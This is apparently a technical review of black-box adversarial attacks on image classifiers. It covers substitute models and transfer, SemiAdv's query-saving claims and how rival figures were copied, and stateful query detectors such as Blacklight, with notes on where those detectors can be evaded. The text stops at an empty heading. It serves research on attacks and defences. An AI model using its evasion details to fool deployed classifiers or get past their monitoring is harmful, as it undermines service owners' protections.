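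Two separately trained networks can have gradients that partly align, even though their weights differ. The usual explanation is that they learn similar features, because the same shapes and textures separate the classes for both. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* builds a query attack on the assumption that the networks learn similar functions. The attack searches along the substitute's class-score gradients, with no other prior information, and the paper reports state-of-the-art results.

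### Smooth substitutes

The formula above uses the gradient at one point, but an attack travels some distance from the original picture. If the substitute's gradient changes sharply along the way, the attack can end up on a small peak in the loss that exists only in the substitute. A model is smooth, with constant σ, if

‖∇L(x) − ∇L(x′)‖ ≤ σ · ‖x − x′‖

for any two images x and x′. A smaller σ means that the gradient changes more slowly.

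*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) offers a competing account of transfer in which smoothness is central. It derives a lower bound on transfer that rises when the two models' gradients are more similar and when the substitute is smoother. The bound also depends on how accurate the models are and how often the adversarial images fool the substitute. Earlier work had linked smoothness and gradient similarity to transfer separately, but the paper studies them together because the attacker's choice of training method can affect both. The bound only limits how bad transfer can get, so a higher bound does not guarantee that more attacks succeed.

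Both accounts include gradient similarity, but they differ on what else makes a good substitute. Demontis and colleagues measure how much the substitute's loss depends on the training sample, while the 2023 paper measures how sharply the loss curves around an image. These two properties are hard to separate in practice, because training that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its data often makes its loss smoother too.

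One way to get a smoother substitute with little compute is to stop training it early. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that undertrained networks make better substitutes and attributed this to lower curvature and fewer local peaks in the loss.

An attack can fit the substitute too closely. In a February 2026 benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make adversarial versions of 1,000 images, with a limit of 16 grey levels. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 49% of images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%. On three other convolutional networks, the single step worked better, fooling them on an average of 45% of images compared with 29% for the ten steps, because the extra steps had mostly exploited quirks of the ResNet-50.

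In SemiAdv's results, by contrast, PGD fooled the target far more often than FGSM did. This may be because Fan and colleagues train their substitute on the target's outputs and on blended images, which probably makes it smoother and closer to the target than an unrelated ResNet-50. They did not measure smoothness, so this explanation is a guess.

### SemiAdv's similarity scores

If similar models have similar gradients, a substitute that agrees with the target on ordinary images should be a good one to attack. Fan and colleagues make this argument and report a "similarity" score at each query budget. The table lists these scores beside the untargeted success rates.

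| Queries | MNIST, similarity | MNIST, success | CIFAR-10, similarity | CIFAR-10, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.2% | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.5% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 82.3% | 65.0% | 62.1% |
| 400 | 97.2% | 84.6% | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| 800 | 97.6% | 85.9% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| 1,600 | 98.6% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 84.3% |

On CIFAR-10, similarity and success rise together and are almost equal from 400 queries onwards. On MNIST, success rises by 12 points, but similarity starts at 95% and has little room to grow, which partly explains the contrast with CIFAR-10. Between 100 and 1,600 queries on MNIST, the gap between similarity and 100% shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.4, and the share of failed attacks falls from 20.6% to 8.7%. Higher similarity therefore goes with higher success on both datasets, but an attacker can infer little from a 95% similarity score about how many attacks will fail.

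It is also unclear what the score measures. Fan and colleagues label it "similarity (measured by accuracy %)" and describe it as similarity in performance, but never define it as the share of images on which the two models give the same label. Similar performance does not guarantee such agreement, since two classifiers that are each 85% accurate could agree on anywhere from 70% to 100% of images, depending on whether they make the same mistakes.

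Fan and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST scores, which rise from 93.9% at 100 queries to 97.7% at 1,600, do not seem to measure fidelity. Even Jagielski and colleagues' near-ideal copies agreed with their target on only 93.4% of test images, so it would be surprising if a substitute built with 100 queries did better. Dividing the substitute's accuracy by the target's would more easily produce such high scores, but Fan and colleagues give no formula.

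The similarity score does not correctly rank substitutes from different methods by attack success. Fan and colleagues also tested a version of the active-learning attack by Li, Yi and Zhang. On MNIST with 1,600 queries, its substitute had a similarity of 86% and its attacks succeeded 88% of the time. SemiAdv with 100 queries had a higher similarity, 95%, but a lower success rate, 79%. The active-learning substitute trains on images near its decision boundaries, so it may copy the target better there than on ordinary digits.

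### Adversarial fidelity on commercial services

Adversarial fidelity, the share of adversarial images on which substitute and target agree, depends on which model the attacker used to make the images. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) defines it inconsistently. The text refers to images that are adversarial for the target, while the note to the formula refers to images made on the substitute. Liang, Li and Pang almost certainly used the substitute, because their targets were commercial services, which do not provide the gradients that PGD needs.

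Adversarial fidelity differs from the attack success rate. Suppose an attacker makes 100 adversarial images of happy faces, and the substitute classifies all of them as sad. The target classifies 16 as sad, 50 as angry and 34 as happy. Adversarial fidelity is 16%, because the two models agree on 16 images. But the untargeted success rate is 66%, because "angry" is also a wrong answer. As long as every image fools the substitute, adversarial fidelity is a lower bound on untargeted success.

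Liang and colleagues studied services from Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and Google. Their image task was to classify faces by expression, with seven or eight categories. (Microsoft has since withdrawn its service for this task.) They trained substitutes on the services' answers, with and without MixMatch, the semi-supervised method that SemiAdv closely follows. They measured adversarial fidelity for this comparison only on Amazon's service, with a dataset called FER+:

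| Queries | Fidelity, queried images only | Fidelity, MixMatch | Adversarial fidelity, queried images only | Adversarial fidelity, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 41.4% | 49.7% | 18.2% | 16.6% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 55.4% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 59.2% | 17.3% | 16.1% |
| 2,048 | 59.7% | 62.3% | 18.6% | 15.7% |

At every query budget, MixMatch raised ordinary fidelity and lowered adversarial fidelity, the latter by up to 2.9 points. Without MixMatch, going from 256 to 2,048 queries raised ordinary fidelity by 18 points but barely raised adversarial fidelity. In this test, at least, an attacker could not have used one kind of fidelity to estimate the other.

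The drop with MixMatch is small enough that chance could explain some of it. In a separate experiment on the same service and dataset, the basic attack with 1,024 queries had an adversarial fidelity of 19.0% instead of 17.3%. That difference is larger than three of the four drops with MixMatch. But all four changes were drops, so the effect may be real but modest.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the blended images are responsible. Blending smooths the substitute's decision boundaries, while the target's boundaries may bend sharply. If the substitute misplaces a boundary slightly, ordinary images mostly keep their labels because they lie far from it, but adversarial images often lie close to a boundary and may be mislabelled. This would explain why MixMatch helps on ordinary images and hurts on adversarial ones. They offer this explanation only as a possibility, and did not measure curvature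 or train MixMatch without the blending.

It also seems to contradict the evidence that smooth substitutes transfer better. Both could be true, because a smooth substitute may yield directions that fool many models but fail to predict which wrong label a particular target will give. This failure would lower adversarial fidelity without lowering untargeted success, and it should matter more for targeted attacks.

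If the substitute misses sharp boundaries, querying the target with adversarial images might help. Liang and colleagues tried this with two attack methods and report a consistent improvement in adversarial fidelity. In their figures for Amazon, however, adversarial fidelity rose in eight of twelve comparisons and fell in four.

### What the face experiments imply for SemiAdv

MixMatch improved ordinary fidelity much less on commercial services than in the laboratory. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, it gave Jagielski and colleagues a gain of 35 points. With 256 queries, it gave Liang and colleagues 8 points on Amazon's service and between 1 and 2 on Microsoft's, depending on the dataset. Liang and colleagues suggest that the laboratory target was too simple, describing it as a one-layer network. That description does not fit the CIFAR-10 target, which was 95.75% accurate, far more than a one-layer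 network could achieve.

A more likely reason is the task. Two photographs of one person, smiling and frowning, may look more alike than photographs of two different people smiling. Unlabelled faces could therefore cluster by person, lighting or pose rather than by expression. Clustering separates ships from frogs more easily.

The experiments show that a gain in the laboratory may shrink on a real service, and that a substitute can agree more with the target on ordinary images without agreeing more on adversarial ones. They cannot show that SemiAdv's attacks would fail on a commercial service, because Liang and colleagues do not report attack success rates for these substitutes and by default gave the attacker full scores rather than only the top label.

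Liang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on active learning as a way to improve SemiAdv. They tested k-Center, the selection rule that worked well with QueryWise on ultrasound images. On Microsoft's service, it never added as much as 1 point of fidelity on one dataset and was worse than random selection at every budget on the other. They suspect that a substitute trained on few answers is too poor to choose good queries, and that by the time it improves, the attacker has used up the budget.

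### Auxiliary images from another source

Liang and colleagues also trained substitutes on one set of faces and measured fidelity on another, and the result depended heavily on the images. On Microsoft's service, a substitute trained on EXPW, a collection of about 27,000 ordinary face photographs, had a fidelity of 84.0% on a different collection, RAFDB, only 1 point below a substitute trained on RAFDB itself. The loss was much greater in the other direction. The RAFDB substitute had a fidelity of 72.8% on EXPW, compared with 84.3% for the substitute trained on EXPW. RAFDB is less than half the size of EXPW, which may be why it covers less of what appears there.

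Size was not the only factor. KDEF contains about as many photographs as FER+, but its subjects posed with exaggerated expressions. On Amazon's service, the KDEF substitute had a fidelity of 77.8% on KDEF and 33.6% on RAFDB, while the FER+ substitute reached 48.3% on RAFDB. *Spanning Attack* found that Flickr8k photographs worked as well as ImageNet ones for search directions. Training a substitute seems to be more sensitive to the source of the images, since the substitute has to learn the boundaries between the target's classes. The KDEF and FER+ figures again measure ordinary fidelity, so they do not show how much a mismatch would reduce attack success.

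### Transfer between architectures

The substitute's architecture matters a great deal for transfer, but it hardly affected fidelity in the face experiments. Apart from the 2012 network AlexNet, the convolutional architectures did about equally well, and varying the size of a ResNet changed fidelity by less than 0.6 points.

Wang and colleagues compared many transfer attacks under the same conditions. Their overall averages include several defended models and the ResNet-50 on which they made most of the images. The table excludes these and gives average untargeted success on three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers.

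| Attack | Main idea | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Ten signed gradient steps | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum from earlier steps | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | Also uses gradients at nearby points | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| MEF | Looks for flat regions of the loss | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | Uses random transformations and perturbations | 98.7% | 94.8% |

I-FGSM (PGD without the random start) and MI-FGSM lose more than half their success when the target is a transformer, whereas OPS loses only 4 points. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can therefore avoid much of this loss by choosing a better attack, although these results allow changes of up to 16 grey levels, twice the usual 8. MEF's results fit the smoothness account, because an adversarial image in a flat region doesn't depend on a small peak in the substitute's loss.

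Attacking several substitutes at once also helps. When Wang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on four convolutional networks together, success on the transformers rose from 22.8% to 54.4%. An attacker could train several substitutes on the same answers from the target, which would take more computing but no more queries. But the networks in the benchmark learned from ImageNet's labels, and substitutes trained on a few hundred answers may gain less because they could share the same mistakes. SemiAdv's models are all convolutional, so its tests don't cover transfer to transformers.

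Targeted attacks transfer much less reliably. OPS, the best untargeted method, succeeded on only 24% of images when it had to make the three convolutional networks produce a chosen label. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations at each step, was the best targeted method, with 83% success on those networks and 74% on the transformers. Wang and colleagues rank Everywhere Attack first in their text, but their table shows it well behind L2T, at 60% and 49%.

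The benchmark also tested dSVA independently. At 16 grey levels, dSVA averaged 90% on the three convolutional networks and 53% on the transformers. LTP, an older generator attack that disrupts the features of an ordinary classifier, averaged 99% and 79%. This adds to the earlier doubt that self-supervised features have a general advantage over features learned from labels.

### Rules for a fair comparison

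Several newer attacks in the benchmark do worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers test a new attack against weak or unsuitable rivals. They recommend the following:

- Compare attacks of the same type, since an attacker can often combine methods of different types.
- Test on convolutional networks, transformers and defended models.
- Use the latest published weights for standard networks, which are often harder to fool.
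- Save adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, because saving rounds every value to a whole grey level and may weaken the perturbation.
- Report the computing cost, as many strong attacks calculate several gradients at every step.

These rules do not cover how the attacker obtained the substitute, because the benchmark mostly starts from already trained networks. A fair comparison of attacks that use auxiliary images would also need to hold constant the number of queries, the number and source of the images, and any pretrained weights.

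### Hardened substitutes

Adversarial training hardens a network by training it on adversarial images. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that hardened networks are also better substitutes. They hardened 36 architectures against perturbations of 2 grey levels, then made adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet images with perturbations limited to 16 grey levels. They used four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

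| Images made on | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitutes | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened substitutes | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Hardening the substitute lowered accuracy by 35 points on hardened targets but only 6 on ordinary, undefended ones. The 35-point drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the hardened networks resist only small perturbations. When Awad and colleagues attacked these networks directly with PGD at 5 grey levels, less than a third of the limit used here, none kept more than 13% accuracy. Even on unperturbed images, the networks' accuracy was only between 50% and 72%.

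Awad and colleagues attribute the pattern to features that networks share. To show which pixels affect a network's answer, they used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the network's gradients as a picture brightens from black to normal. For a photograph of an ostrich, a hardened DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should fool more networks than one that disrupts a texture only some of them use. But a few example pictures are weak evidence for this, and smoothness could explain the result equally well. They measured neither smoothness nor gradient alignment.

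Hardening a model usually makes it less accurate on unaltered images. The four hardened substitutes classified only 59% to 65% of such images correctly, yet adversarial images made with them fooled ordinary targets more often than those made with ordinary substitutes. An attacker who chose a substitute by its accuracy on unaltered images could easily reject the more effective one.

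## How the saving in queries is counted

A search attack needs queries for every picture, while a substitute model needs them only for training, so the number of queries a substitute saves depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. Fan and colleagues claim that SemiAdv needs up to 12 times fewer queries than rival attacks, but they do not say for how many pictures.

Let Q be the number of queries spent on training, q the average number spent on each picture, n the number of pictures and s the success rate. Then

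queries per success = (Q + nq) / (ns)

For a pure search attack, Q is zero and n cancels, so each success takes q/s queries however many pictures there are. For SemiAdv, q is zero and the number of queries per success falls as n grows. Suya and colleagues use the term hybrid attacks for those in which both Q and q are above zero. One kind uses a substitute to find a good starting point or good search directions, then queries the target to complete the attack.

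### From one picture to ten thousand

With 1,600 queries on CIFAR-10, SemiAdv had a success rate of 84.3%. Spread over the pictures attacked, that is about 1,900 queries per success for one picture, 19 for a hundred and 0.19 for ten thousand.

The query count can fall below one only because the formula leaves out the query that sends the finished image to the target. Counts for search attacks include that query, since the last image such an attack sends is the one that fools the target. Adding one query per picture raises SemiAdv's count for ten thousand pictures from 0.19 to 1.4 and hardly changes the other two counts.

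A suitable search attack for comparison is the Bayes Attack by Shukla and colleagues, which also sees only the winning class. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 70.38% of images, with an average of 75.88 queries. That average covers only the successes. Each failure used up the full budget of 1,000 queries, so the average over all images is

q = 0.7038 × 75.88 + 0.2962 × 1,000 ≈ 350

and the cost per success is 350/0.7038, or about 497 queries. At that price, the 1,600-query substitute becomes cheaper from the fourth picture. Someone who took the published 76 queries at face value would conclude that it becomes cheaper only from the 26th.

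The two attacks also have different success rates in this comparison. With 400 queries, SemiAdv succeeded on 73.8% of images, much closer to the Bayes Attack's 70.4%. For a single picture, SemiAdv then needs 542 queries per success, and the Bayes Attack needs 497. At similar success rates, the two attacks therefore need about the same number of queries for one picture, and SemiAdv needs fewer for two or more.

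An attacker can also lower the number of queries per success by giving up early. Failures account for 296 of the Bayes Attack's 350 queries per image. Since successes took 76 queries on average, at most 30% of them can have needed 250 or more. A cap of 250 queries would therefore leave a success rate of at least 49% and use at most 260 queries per success. SemiAdv with 100 queries has similar results, with a success rate of 47.5% and 211 queries per success when attacking one picture. An attacker who needs one particular picture to work may still prefer the larger query limit, so the number of queries per success means little without the success rate.

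The break-even points are rough because they compare results from different experiments. Shukla and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network with 82.5% accuracy, under a limit of 12.75 grey levels. SemiAdv attacked larger networks, under an unstated limit that was probably at least 7 grey levels. Even so, no reasonable correction would make a search take fewer queries than SemiAdv for hundreds of pictures.

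### Averages that leave out failures

Averaging queries over successes alone can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The table uses Shukla and colleagues' results for untargeted attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. In the last column, each failure counts as 1,000 queries. OPT is the predecessor of Sign-OPT.

| Attack | Dataset | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
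|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes Attack | MNIST | 90.35% | 28 | 134 |
| Bayes Attack | CIFAR-10 | 70.38% | 76 | 497 |
| Sign-OPT | CIFAR-10 | 31.87% | 679 | 2,817 |
| OPT | CIFAR-10 | 12.55% | 271 | 7,239 |

On CIFAR-10, OPT needs more than twice as many queries as Sign-OPT when failures are counted. Averaged over successes alone, it appears to need less than half as many, because it succeeded only on roughly the easiest eighth of the images, and easy images take few queries. A weak attack can therefore have a very low average query count when failures are left out.

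The same thing happens with SignHunter, one of the attacks that Fan and colleagues compare with SemiAdv. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, estimate only the sign of each gradient entry and ignore its size. Their attack needs the target's scores, from which it computes the loss, and works as follows:

1. Choose a random sign for every value in the image, and move each value by the full limit in that direction.
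2. Flip all the signs and query the target. Keep the flip unless it lowers the loss.
3. Do the same with the first half of the signs, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values.
4. Stop as soon as the target gives a wrong answer.

If all gradient entries have the same size and the first guess is right on exactly one half of the image, three queries are enough to correct every sign. On MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 (76.5 grey levels), SignHunter fooled the target on every image in an average of 12 queries.

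SignHunter does less well under an L2 limit because it always spreads the change evenly over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 692 queries per success and failed on 21% of images. Each failure used 10,000 queries, and including these raises the average to about 3,350 queries per success, nearly five times the published figure. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also include failures when they calculate the total number of queries each attack used.

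Even a small failure rate can affect the mean query count when the budget is large. In the *Spanning Attack* results on ResNet-50, searching only the span of the unlabelled images cut the mean from 590 queries to 330, and failures from 2.9% to 0.9%. If those means cover only successes, counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives means of 889 and 421, so the usual method, which leaves out failures, would understate the saving.

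### Where SemiAdv's figures for its rivals come from

Fan and colleagues list a "query number" for each attack and define it as the upper bound on the queries an attack may use. For several rivals, though, the numbers are exactly 100 times the averages in earlier papers. These are the untargeted entries:

| Attack | Dataset | Average in the earlier paper | "Query number" in SemiAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
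| Bayes Attack | MNIST | 27.56 | 2,756 |
| Bayes Attack | CIFAR-10 | 75.88 | 7,588 |
| Sign-OPT | MNIST | 682.36 | 68,236 |
| Sign-OPT | CIFAR-10 | 679.39 | 67,939 |
| BO-ADMM | MNIST | 52.1 | 5,210 |
| BO-ADMM | CIFAR-10 | 46.3 | 4,630 |

The first four averages come from Shukla and colleagues, and the BO-ADMM averages from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*. The success rates also match to the last published digit, except that Shukla and colleagues give Sign-OPT 7.02% on MNIST and Fan and colleagues give it 47.02%, a difference that looks like a typing error. The query numbers for targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern.

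Fan and colleagues almost certainly copied these results instead of rerunning the attacks. The results match old ones on small convolutional networks to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if they came from new experiments on Fan and colleagues' larger targets.

They do not explain the factor of 100. Perhaps they wanted the total for 100 pictures, which would make the comparison with a substitute reasonable for an attacker with about that many. But that total would still leave out the failures, and it does not fit their definition. An upper bound for the Bayes Attack would be 1,000 queries per image.

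Fan and colleagues list SignHunter at 10,622 queries with a 91.25% success rate on MNIST, and at 12,510 queries with an 85.00% success rate on CIFAR-10. Dividing by 100 would give 106 and 125 queries per picture. Either MNIST count is far higher than the 12 queries that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report, with 100% success, under their L-infinity limit. A tighter limit would make the attack harder, but Fan and colleagues do not state one for this entry.

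DaST's entry of more than ten million is a total for any number of pictures, because Zhou and colleagues used their queries for training, as SemiAdv does. The figure may be too high for the version of DaST that receives full scores. In the experiment on Microsoft Azure, that version stopped improving after 2 million queries, while the hard-label version took 20 million.

Another entry, "Pre-Trained", is wrong. Fan and colleagues list it at more than ten million queries, but it needs none. It is a baseline substitute that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same training set as the target.

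### Attacks under different conditions

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's auxiliary data. They also consider whether the attacker can download pretrained models. They complain that researchers often give a new attack more of these advantages than the older attacks they test it against. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack substitute models as well, and the newer paper's claim that its attack was better no longer held.

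The perturbation limit has to match too. Fan and colleagues say they evaluated every attack under DaST's limit, but the copied results come from experiments with other limits. The table gives the conditions on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | What the target returns | Size of the perturbation | Auxiliary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAdv | Winning class | Limit unstated, probably at least 7 grey levels | 25,000 |
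| Bayes Attack | Winning class | Limit of 12.75 grey levels | None |
| SignHunter | Scores | Limit of 12 grey levels, or an L2 limit | None |
| BO-ADMM | Scores | Largest change averages 158 grey levels | None |
| DaST with scores | Scores | L2 norm averages 1.10 with PGD | None |

BO-ADMM is the oddest choice for comparison. Zhao and colleagues set its limit to 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows any change. On average, the most heavily altered value in an image moved by 158 grey levels out of 255, which a person would notice at once. However, these were targeted attacks, which are harder, and Fan and colleagues list them as untargeted.

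Zhao and colleagues had a better attack in the same paper, ZO-ADMM, which estimates the gradient along random directions. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 98.7% of targeted attacks, with an average of 421 queries and a largest change of about 10 grey levels. The 421 queries cover only the search up to the first success. The attack then keeps shrinking the perturbation, so getting down to 10 grey levels probably took more queries. SemiAdv's targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 was 54.7%. A comparison with ZO-ADMM would have been unequal because ZO-ADMM needs scores, but the comparison with BO-ADMM is unequal too.

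DaST's success rates also depend on which published results are quoted. Fan and colleagues give it 29.1% on CIFAR-10 and 54.0% on MNIST, which are Zhou and colleagues' results with PGD. With BIM, another name for I-FGSM, the same substitutes reached 59.7% and 96.4%, so 29.1% understates what DaST can do. With a VGG-13 substitute instead of a ResNet-50, BIM reached 93.1% on CIFAR-10, well above SemiAdv's 84.3%. However, the target there was a VGG-16, and an attacker could not count on having a substitute so similar to the target.

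The fairest comparison is with the active-learning attack by Li, Yi and Zhang, because it also uses its queries to train a substitute. Fan and colleagues report that SemiAdv succeeded on 84.3% of CIFAR-10 images with 1,600 queries, while the better version of the active-learning attack succeeded on 72.5% with 6,400, four times as many. That would be a substantial saving. But in their own tests on CIFAR-10, Li, Yi and Zhang needed only 400 queries to bring the target's accuracy down to 10%. Differences in the target and the perturbation limit may explain this discrepancy. Both attacks would have to be rerun under the same conditions to show how large SemiAdv's advantage is.

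Query counts also leave out the attacker's own computing. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing transfer attacks by running time, and found that some attacks do notably better when allowed to use all the available time. SemiAdv's settings for CIFAR-10 require 25,600 training steps before it produces its first adversarial image.

### The 12-fold claim

None of the untargeted rivals gives a ratio of 12, even with Fan and colleagues' own numbers. Dividing each rival's query number by SemiAdv's 1,600 gives:

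| Rival | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes Attack | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| BO-ADMM | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| SignHunter | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 43 | 42 |
| DaST | over 6,250 | over 6,250 |

The claim most likely comes from the comparison with SignHunter, since its success rates are close to SemiAdv's and Fan and colleagues write that it needs about ten times more queries. For targeted attacks, the Bayes Attack uses 8.1 to 9.3 times as many queries as SemiAdv. The ratios for Sign-OPT and DaST are far larger, but Fan and colleagues report much lower success rates for both.

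The saving depends on how many pictures the attacker alters, so no single ratio can describe it. Compared with the Bayes Attack, with that attack's failures included, the 1,600-query substitute needs nearly four times as many queries for one picture. The saving reaches 12-fold at about 50 pictures and about 360-fold at ten thousand. SemiAdv can therefore save far more than Fan and colleagues claim, but only for an attacker with many pictures to alter.

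### What the attacker's images are worth

The formula doesn't count the auxiliary images. SemiAdv uses 1,600 queries and DaST, which starts without any such images, uses 20 million, which suggests that the images save a large number of queries.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that unlabelled images matter more to a copying attack than how the attacker chooses queries. They illustrate this with a classifier whose decision boundary is a straight line, y = αx, and an attacker who cares only about inputs with x between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, two points anywhere on the boundary are enough to find it. If the boundary instead bends outside the range, with one separate line on each side, an attacker who doesn't know where the useful range lies has to estimate five numbers and needs at least six points. With two more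 lines on each side, it takes ten. The useful part of the boundary is the same in every case, so the extra queries go to parts the attacker doesn't need. An attacker with images from the useful range would avoid those queries.

Attacks on image classifiers can waste far more queries in this way. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier. In their experiments, which gave the attacker full scores, adding images from other sources to a set of suitable ones made little difference.

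They also estimate the cost of the two kinds of attack. At Amazon's rate of 4 cents per label, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images costs 2,400 dollars. Copying a model with 20 million synthetic queries is cheaper than labelling only if each query costs less than 0.012 cents. With 3,000 real images, the break-even price is 80 cents per query. The same calculation for SemiAdv gives 1.50 dollars per query. At the 2018 price of 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries, training SemiAdv would cost less than 4 dollars, and training DaST would cost 48,000 dollars.

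Those break-even prices are for someone who wants a working classifier of their own, and an attacker who wants to fool the target might pay more. But Shafran and colleagues' main conclusion weakens the case for SemiAdv. They find that when the attacker already has suitable images, querying the target mostly just provides labels for them and reveals little else about the target's decision boundaries. The attacker could pay people 64 dollars to label the same 1,600 images and would not have to query the target at all.

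Shafran and colleagues did not test whether that would work as well for attacks, because they measured only the copy's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' baseline provides some evidence. On CIFAR-10, with BIM, a substitute trained on the target's own training set with ordinary labels fooled the target on 59.2% of images, compared with 59.7% for DaST. But on the Azure digit classifier, a substitute trained on MNIST's ordinary labels succeeded on 66.3% of images, while DaST's hard-label substitute, trained on the classifier's own answers, reached 98.4%. That classifier was only 91.9% accurate, so its answers may have differed from ordinary labels often enough for training on them to help.

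CIFAR-10 comes with labels, so Fan and colleagues could easily have tested this by training SemiAdv on 1,600 of them. If the attack had succeeded almost as often as it did with labels obtained through queries, most of its queries would have provided only information that a person could have supplied.

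## Defences that limit queries or harden the model

In most of the experiments so far, the target's owner takes no countermeasures. In practice, the owner of an online classifier sees every query and can look for suspicious patterns, give less informative answers, or charge more for each answer. The owner can also retrain the classifier so that small perturbations are less likely to fool it, which affects even an attacker who never sends a query.

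### Detecting near-duplicate queries

A search attack sends thousands of versions of one picture, each almost identical to the last, which honest users rarely do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a stateful detector based on this difference. It keeps a record of earlier queries instead of judging each image alone.

1. A small neural network, the similarity encoder, turns each query into a list of 256 numbers.
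2. The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from the same user whose lists are closest to the new one, and averages the distances.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack. The service then cancels the account and clears its record.

Comparing raw pixels would be easier, but an attacker could defeat that by shifting or rotating the picture slightly, which changes nearly every pixel value. The encoder learns to ignore such changes by minimising

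L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of two versions of one picture, such as a photograph and a rotated copy, while e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two different pictures. The first term pulls e₁ and e₂ together, and the second pushes e₃ and e₄ apart until the distance between them is at least m.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if someone sent them as ordinary queries. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day would have about a thousand false alarms, and they accept that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

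In tests, two targeted attacks that use only the predicted class eventually succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed a new account after each detection. The hard-label version of NES, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, averaged 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections.

The detector caught both the NES and Boundary attacks at practically every opportunity. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that a detector that has to store k queries first can flag at most one query in every k + 1. With k at 50, the limit is one in 51, or about 6,376 detections for NES and 289 for the Boundary attack.

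### Blacklight's fingerprints

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, try to flag nearly all of an attacker's queries, so that the service can reject them individually. Their system compares each query with earlier ones from every user, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It works as follows:

1. Round every pixel value to a coarser scale, which removes many tiny changes.
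2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and slide a short window along it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 values has 3,053 possible positions.
3. Combine the contents of each window with a secret random value and compute a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if anything in the window changes.
4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
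5. Flag a new query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with any stored fingerprint.

Changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprint usually changes by one hash or none. The attacker doesn't know the secret value, so they cannot work out which windows to alter. Fingerprints are also much faster to compare than images. Comparing one ImageNet image pixel by pixel with a million stored ones took 23 minutes on a six-core server.

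The table gives the results on MNIST. ECO is another score-based search attack, and HopSkipJump is a version of the Boundary attack that also estimates gradients.

| Attack | Target returns | Queries flagged | Queries until first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99.4% | 2 |
| NES | Winning class | 98.9% | 2 |
| ECO | Scores | 99.9% | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | Winning class | 98.3% | 6 |
| Boundary | Winning class | 61.6% | 19 |

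Blacklight flagged 64.0% of the Boundary attack's queries on a traffic-sign classifier, the first after 22 queries. Li, Shan and colleagues report that no attack succeeded once the service rejected every flagged query, even when the attacker was allowed 100,000 queries.

They also report that the older detector flags less than 2% of an attack's queries. The detector can flag at most one query in 51, so that figure doesn't measure how well it recognises similar images. The limit is still a weakness, because an attacker who gets answers to 50 of every 51 queries can continue from another account. In their tests, between 78% and 100% of attacks on the older system succeeded.

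Searching within the span of unlabelled photographs is unlikely to get past Blacklight. It roughly halves the number of queries, but each query would still be a slightly altered copy of the same picture, and Blacklight detects most searches within six queries. Li, Shan and colleagues also simulated an attacker who learns the exact gradient from every query, which is far more than any real search attack learns. Blacklight detected 81% of these attacks when they used the white-box method PGD, and all of them when they used another, Carlini-Wagner.

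The honest traffic in both sets of experiments consisted of unrelated pictures. A service that analyses video would receive many near-duplicates from honest users, so it would have to tolerate more similarity before raising an alarm.

### Disguising the queries

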